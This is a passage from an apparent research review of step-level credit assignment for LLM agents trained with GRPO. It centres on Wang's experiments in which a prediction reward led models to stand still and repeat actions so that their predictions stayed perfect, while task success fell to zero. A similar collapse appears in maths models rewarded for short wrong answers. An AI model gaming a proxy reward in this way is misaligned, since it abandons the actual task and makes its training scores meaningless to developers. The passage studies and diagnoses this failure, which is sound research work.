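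For agents, the balance could shift either way. Continuing from the middle of a household game requires restoring the game and playing many more steps, so each estimate takes more computation. But the maths model already solved many problems, so GRPO had plenty of successes to learn from. On the TEV tasks, where success was rare, the 9-billion-parameter model learned nothing from the final reward alone, which also took more computation per update than the dense reward. Sampled continuations would not necessarily help there either, because they rarely succeed when the task is too hard for the model.

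### Choosing between group comparisons and step rewards

| Source of step credit | Extra information | Extra computing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared states (GiGPO) | A way to recognise repeated states | Almost none | Compares situations that only look alike |
| Milestones (BEACON) | Subgoals that the game reports | Little | Reinforces subgoals that do not lead to success |
| Answer key (TEV) | The correct state at every stage | A check after every turn | Can favour safe partial progress |
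| Learned progress model (RSPO) | Finished episodes with outcomes | A reward model and extra training of a copy | Scores failed behaviour highly |
| Hindsight probability (HCAPO) | The successful outcome | 8.3% of training time | Favours predictable actions |
| Hindsight verdicts (MISE) | A score for the episode | A judgement of every action | Overrates harmless but useless actions |
| Separate judge (ProCAP) | Written rules for judging turns | A 27-billion-parameter judge | Passes on the judge's errors |
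| Sampled continuations | A way to restart from the middle | Up to 91% of generated tokens | Noisy when continuations are few |

Group comparisons are the better starting point when attempts often pass through the same states and at least some of them succeed. They need no extra knowledge of the task, and they match hindsight scoring on ALFWorld and WebShop. Step rewards are more useful when states rarely repeat or whole groups fail, if someone can check progress reliably. An answer key is the best way to check progress but takes the most work to prepare.

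Zhang argues that scores from judges, critics and reward models are only proxies for real credit until researchers calibrate them against the outcomes when the model continues from a step or takes a different action. Sampling continuations throughout training takes too much compute, but a few hundred could test a less compute-intensive step reward before a long run. Such a test would reveal a reward that favours checking the inventory, but it could not guarantee a gain. Singh and colleagues' gradient test ranked the continuation rewards correctly but overestimated the accuracy they would reach by one to two points.

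## A controlled test of one dense reward under group normalisation

A step reward that is accurate and takes almost no compute can still ruin a training run because of how the program turns it into advantages. Wang tested this by keeping one step reward fixed and changing how the program used it.

The reward is for predicting what happens next. At every step, the model writes an action and a short prediction of the next observation: where it will be, whether objects will be visible, and the state of any container there. A fixed rule compares this with the game's reply and gives a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for the step is

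0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

If the score rises from 0.5 on one step to 1 on the next, the model receives a reward of 0.05. Over an episode, these rewards add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last and first scores, so they can change the total by at most 0.1, while success gives a reward of 10. The theorem on potential-based shaping covered earlier does not apply, although the formula looks like that kind of shaping, because Φ depends on the model's own predictions.

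Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on ALFWorld. Some runs used WebShop or HiddenRule-Gym, a small game Wang built from rooms and devices with hidden rules. Each update used 32 episodes in eight groups of four. Runs normally lasted 150 updates and used a quarter as many episodes as Feng and colleagues did. Wang also wrote down predictions and published a digital fingerprint of each before the matching runs finished, so readers can check that the predictions did not change afterwards.

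The success rates below are averages of the last six validation checks unless stated otherwise, and small differences between single runs mean little.

### How a tiny reward becomes a full-size advantage

Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, and their prediction scores rise by different amounts from the first step to the last.

| Failed episode | Total rise in prediction score | Reward, coefficient 0.1 | Reward, coefficient 0.01 | Advantage in both cases |
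|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | +1.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.8 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.0245. With 0.01, both are ten times smaller, so the coefficient cancels in GRPO's formula. Episode A fails but receives an advantage of +1.6 for its better predictions, only slightly less than the +1.73 that a single success in a group of four would receive.

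In a group with one success, the standard deviation would be about 4.3, so the gap between episodes A and C would make their advantages differ by only about 0.01. The prediction reward therefore has little effect on the advantages when some attempts succeed, but largely determines them when none do.

Wang's general formula includes the penalty for invalid actions. If every episode in the group fails, sᵢ is the total rise in episode i's prediction score, pᵢ is its total penalty and λ is the coefficient, then

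Âᵢ = [λ(sᵢ − s̄) − (pᵢ − p̄)] / (std + ε)

The bars mark group averages, and ε is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. When the prediction scores vary much more than the penalties, the expression is approximately (sᵢ − s̄) divided by the standard deviation of s, so λ cancels out. In the example above, even a coefficient of 0.0001 would give episode A an advantage of 1.57.

When the penalties vary more, they dominate the advantages in the same way. Under ordinary GRPO with no prediction reward, four failed episodes with 3, 1, 0 and 0 invalid actions would receive advantages of −1.6, 0, +0.8 and +0.8. Groups in which every episode fails can therefore teach a model to write valid actions, which is useful early in training. The baseline runs had this penalty and none of them collapsed, so Wang attributes the collapses to the prediction reward.

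### Why pooling steps matters

Unlike the example, which compares whole episodes, Wang's program compared individual steps. It calculated one mean and one standard deviation over every step of all four episodes, up to 200 values, and gave each step an advantage based on its own reward. This affects the size of the advantages and what the agent learns from them.

No advantage can exceed 2 in a pool of four values, but the limit is about 14 in a pool of 200. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9. Without the division, the magnitudes were about 0.1.

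Pooling steps also removes the cancellation that made the reward look safe. Suppose an episode's prediction score alternates between 0.5 and 1. The total reward barely changes, but the step rewards alternate between +0.05 and −0.05, and dividing by their standard deviation turns these into about +1 and −1. The score Φₜ₋₁ is already fixed when the model writes step t, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The model is therefore rewarded directly for a high Φₜ, while the matching deduction falls on the next step, which is a separate training sample.

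A model can raise Φₜ by learning how the game works, or by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. Standing still and repeating one action makes the next observation completely predictable. Wang's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to avoid surprise: why doesn't a creature with that aim stay in a dark room?

### Collapse at three model sizes

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the prediction reward initially raised success above the baseline's at the same point in training, but success then fell to zero.

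| Model | Early peak | Decline begins | 0% success from | Baseline at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | Steps 15–20 | Step 30 | 20.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | About step 45 | Step 85 | 49.5% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | About step 48 | Step 65 | 32.8% |

All three models ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding, and their episodes always ran to the 50-step limit. In replays, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier visited an average of 1.25 places per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 places and 21% for a healthy model.

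The decline is self-reinforcing. As the model's behaviour becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, more groups fail completely, and the prediction reward determines more of the update. In a run with groups of eight, Wang logged the share of all-fail groups rising from 50–60% early on to 100%, where it stayed from about the time validation success reached zero. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25%.

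Neither a smaller coefficient nor a larger group prevented the collapse. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, up to 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. With groups of 4, 8 and 16 and the same number of episodes, success reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80. Counting both games and all model sizes, all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward throughout and left the usual division in place collapsed. (This count leaves out HiddenRule-Gym, where the baseline barely beat random play and had little success to lose.)

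Wang had predicted that larger models would collapse later, but the middle-sized model lasted longest. Wang now describes the timing of collapse as a race between learning the task and learning to be predictable. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because a second run with the 4-billion-parameter model first scored 0% at step 55, 30 steps earlier than the original run.

### What came too late and what worked

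Wang tried three ways to rescue a collapsing or collapsed model, and none worked.

- **More training.** The smallest model trained for another 120 steps after its collapse and never recovered.
- **Fading out the reward slowly.** The coefficient fell gradually to zero, but the decline began at about step 57, when it was still 0.068. The last 30 steps were almost plain GRPO and brought no recovery.
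- **Removing the division afterwards.** Wang took a model that had first scored 0% 70 steps earlier and trained it for 50 steps without dividing by the standard deviation. Its largest advantages fell to about 0.1, but all 11 validation checks found no success.

Those 11 checks cover 352 episodes. A model that still succeeded 1% of the time would have about a 3% chance of failing all 352. Once every episode fails and every prediction is correct, each reward is the same for every episode, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

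Changes made before the decline did prevent the collapse. All runs in the next table used the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with the same seed.

| Training run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
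| Prediction reward, withdrawn during the early gain | 40.1% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately and capped | 31.2% |

Changing only the division raised the result from 1.0% to 51.6%, which is strong evidence that the division was necessary for this collapse. The prediction reward did not improve the result, since the run without it did just as well.

Dropping all-fail groups prevented the collapse while keeping the division, which supports the same explanation. That run finished about ten points below the baseline, possibly because dropping the groups removed between 23% and 77% of the samples in each update.

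Normalising the prediction reward separately and capping it at 0.1 avoided the collapse but slowed learning. The reward contributed less to the advantages than in the healthy run without division (about 0.07, compared with 0.098), so the size of the contribution alone does not determine the harm. Separate normalisation scales even meaningless differences to the same size, whereas without division the contribution shrinks as the differences shrink. Singh and colleagues also normalised their dense reward separately and added it to GRPO's advantage with its own weight. In their experiments the harm did depend on the weight. Values up to 1 left accuracy within 3 points of standard GRPO, and only a weight of 5 did serious damage.

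Results from other algorithms also fit the explanation. GiGPO with the division collapsed when Wang added the prediction reward. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by a group's standard deviation, did not collapse, and neither did a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. These are single runs, so they are better evidence about which methods collapse than about which is best. Removing the division does not prevent every instability, since Li and colleagues' GRPO runs on WebShop still crashed without it.

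### Which small rewards are dangerous

Wang proposes that a dense reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while the task reward does not. Replacing the prediction reward with other signals gave mixed support for this.

A reward for the model's stated confidence soon became almost constant, and that run finished level with the baseline. A reward for improved predictions, with no deduction when they got worse, kept varying, and that run reached only 28.1% success. Random rewards with the same variance as the prediction reward lowered success to 23.4%, but never to zero. Wang concludes that a complete collapse also requires a signal the model can control.

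Meeting these two conditions does not guarantee a collapse. The rewards for improved predictions and for recalling facts met both but only slowed learning, with the recall reward finishing at 44.3%. Wang had expected both rewards to be harmless and revised the criterion after these results, so it still needs to be tested on other signals.

Maths experiments show the same effect with a different reward. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 for length, so the shortest wrong answers scored better than longer ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% after 40 updates, and its final replies in the failed runs were only a few tokens long. When Yu removed the division, the model finished at 71.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model tested on harder problems scored 0% with the division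 and 67.5% without it.

Some training programs drop groups in which every attempt has the same score, since these carry no signal. Yu found that this can fail depending on which score the program is set to check. When it checked the total reward, the length penalty gave failed attempts different totals, so the all-fail groups stayed in the update and accuracy averaged 4.0% over four runs. When it checked only whether the answers were correct, accuracy averaged 75.4%, also over four runs.

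The effect of the reward also depended on which wrong answers it favoured. Favouring the longest wrong answer or wrong answers in the right format caused no collapse in single runs. A long wrong answer still contains an attempt at the problem, unlike a one-token answer. Standing still in ALFWorld is similarly destructive.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found that a length term with a weight of only 0.01 on wrong answers was enough to destabilise training. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps. The model also received a bonus for short correct answers, and one of two runs with only that bonus collapsed too, so the penalty on wrong answers was not the only cause of instability.

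The division can also enlarge random errors in a reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that the error in GRPO's estimated gradient is at least

(1/K) · σ²(x)/RV(x) · E[‖s‖²]

K is the group size, σ²(x) measures the randomness in the scoring, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier limit on the gradient. Halving the spread of rewards cuts RV(x) to a quarter, so this minimum error becomes four times as large. Wang's fixed rule has no scoring noise, so the collapse came from a consistent push in the wrong direction. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

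### A warning rule tested on new runs

Wang's warning rule requires three things:

1. Entropy has fallen.
2. Prediction accuracy is at least 0.95.
3. The average episode lasts at least 95% of the step limit, or 47.5 of 50 steps in ALFWorld.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 others. Three of these collapsed, and the rule flagged them 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to nearly zero and stayed there. It gave one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, for the model rewarded for its stated confidence.

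Entropy alone would have been misleading. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.095 while success was rising. In another, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Both values are below 0.10, the level at which Verma recommends acting.

This is a better test than most warning signs have had, because it includes healthy runs, but it is small. A rule that caught only 37% of collapses would still catch three out of three about once in 20 tries. Wang had also drawn on two of the 11 healthy runs in deciding that entropy was not enough, so only nine are independent. The test left out several runs that collapsed later. The rule needs a prediction reward to monitor, and even a correct warning is useful only if it comes before the decline begins, since Wang found no way to reverse it afterwards.

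### The same signal as an extra loss

Wang also used the predictions in a supervised *auxiliary loss* instead of a reward. After each update from the task reward, Wang trained the model to make the correct description of the next observation more likely. This loss is not normalised by the group's mean or standard deviation.

Wang ran placebos to test whether the correct descriptions mattered. One used descriptions from the wrong steps, and another kept the format but filled it with random words unrelated to the game.

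| Text in the auxiliary loss, 4 billion parameters | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard GRPO) | 49.5% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Correct next observation | 69.3% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| Observation from another step | 76.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% | 61.8% |
| Random words in the same format | 73.4% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 70.6% |

The auxiliary loss raised success by about 14 points on average, but wrong descriptions worked as well as correct ones, so learning how the game responds cannot explain the gain. Extra computing cannot explain it either, because repeating the ordinary update without an auxiliary loss gave 48.9% success. Random words without the format gave 61.5%, and adding random noise to the update in place of the loss gave 43.2%. Wang suggests that the extra training acts as a regulariser, steadying learning without teaching anything about the task,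 but the runs do not show how it does this.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained it only to predict observations, with no reward for completing tasks, and tested it on ALFWorld. Its success rate on a single attempt was 11.5% before training, 37.3% after training on correct observations and 34.6% after training on mismatched ones. Training with a reward decided by a coin flip still raised the success rate to 30.4%.

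The mismatched training had made the model's predictions much less accurate, so most of the gain did not come from knowing the game better. When the prompt did not list the available actions, the model trained on correct observations did worst of the three, at 9.0% compared with 14.5% and 14.3%. Che and colleagues observed that all the trained models wrote fewer invalid actions and got stuck in loops less often. The coin-flip result seems to conflict with Wang's noise run, but Che and colleagues' models had more room for general improvement because they started from a low success rate and received no other training.

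At 8 billion parameters, the auxiliary loss with correct descriptions became unreliable, reaching 72.4% with one seed and 0% with two, as mentioned earlier. One failed run had been the best of all the 8-billion-parameter runs, with 71.9% success by step 40, before it fell to zero at about step 85. In the other, replies shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Neither run received a prediction reward, so an enlarged prediction reward cannot explain these collapses. The warning rule does not cover them either, because episodes did not stretch to the step limit.

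The run with wrong descriptions reached 78.6%, and the run with correct descriptions at half the usual weight reached 65.1% on a seed that had failed at full weight. Wang reads this as a sign that correct descriptions at full weight are the risky combination, but the sample is too small to establish this. Even if every run with an auxiliary loss had a two-thirds chance of failing, there would be an 11% chance that neither of these two runs failed.

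### WebShop and the prediction rewards that worked

The reward also failed on WebShop, where Wang used the 4-billion-parameter model and a shop in two sizes.

| WebShop run | 1,000 products | 1.18 million products |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 59.4% | Not run |
| Auxiliary loss, correct descriptions | 71.4% and 50.5% (two seeds) | Not run |
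| Auxiliary loss, wrong descriptions | 70.3% | Not run |

In the small shop, the model with the prediction reward never rose above 9.4%. In the large shop, it kept up with the baseline for about 60 steps and then collapsed. WebShop gives partial scores, so there are no groups in which every attempt scores exactly zero. Wang attributes the failures to partial scores that sometimes differ so little that the prediction reward still dominates. Removing the division from group normalisation rescued training, which fits this explanation, but Wang did not log how much each reward contributed to the spread. The auxiliary loss beat the baseline with one seed and fell below it with the other, so its benefit on WebShop is unproven.

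Prediction rewards have worked in other studies, where the set-up avoided the combination that Wang tested.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) used a prediction reward in a separate stage before training on task success. ALFWorld success averaged 87.9% over three runs with both stages, compared with 81.0% with task training alone. In the first stage, the model predicted the results of actions taken from stored episodes, so it could not make its predictions easier by choosing uneventful actions. The prediction reward and the task reward were never in the same group.

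*Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the division but multiplied the task reward by 1 plus the prediction score. A failed episode with a task reward of zero therefore still earns zero, however good its predictions are. If every episode in a group fails this way, the rewards are all equal and the division has no differences to enlarge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Role-Agent* reached 90.9% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. It also gave the model extra practice on tasks similar to those it had failed, so the prediction reward may account for only part of the gain.

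*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for describing and predicting images in five kinds of task. It used PPO, which does not divide by a group's standard deviation. The model's average score rose from 0.21 before training to 0.82 after.

These successes fit Wang's explanation but do not test it, because each study also changed other things. Wang's HiddenRule-Gym runs include another possible success. The success rate was 24.0% when the model had to predict features that revealed about half of the game's hidden state and the program did not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO without the reward reached 8.3%, but it did divide by the standard deviation, so the two runs differ in more than the reward.

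All the collapses come from one family of models and one way of scoring predictions, and most of the variations were run with a single seed. The small training budget may also have made collapse more likely. With 32 episodes per update, the model learns the task more slowly and spends longer in the phase when most groups fail. Published GRPO runs with 128 episodes reach success rates of 73% to 83% on ALFWorld with other models, and at that budget success might become common before the prediction reward dominates training. Wang did not test this. A larger budget would shorten the model's exposure to the effect of the division without changing the arithmetic.
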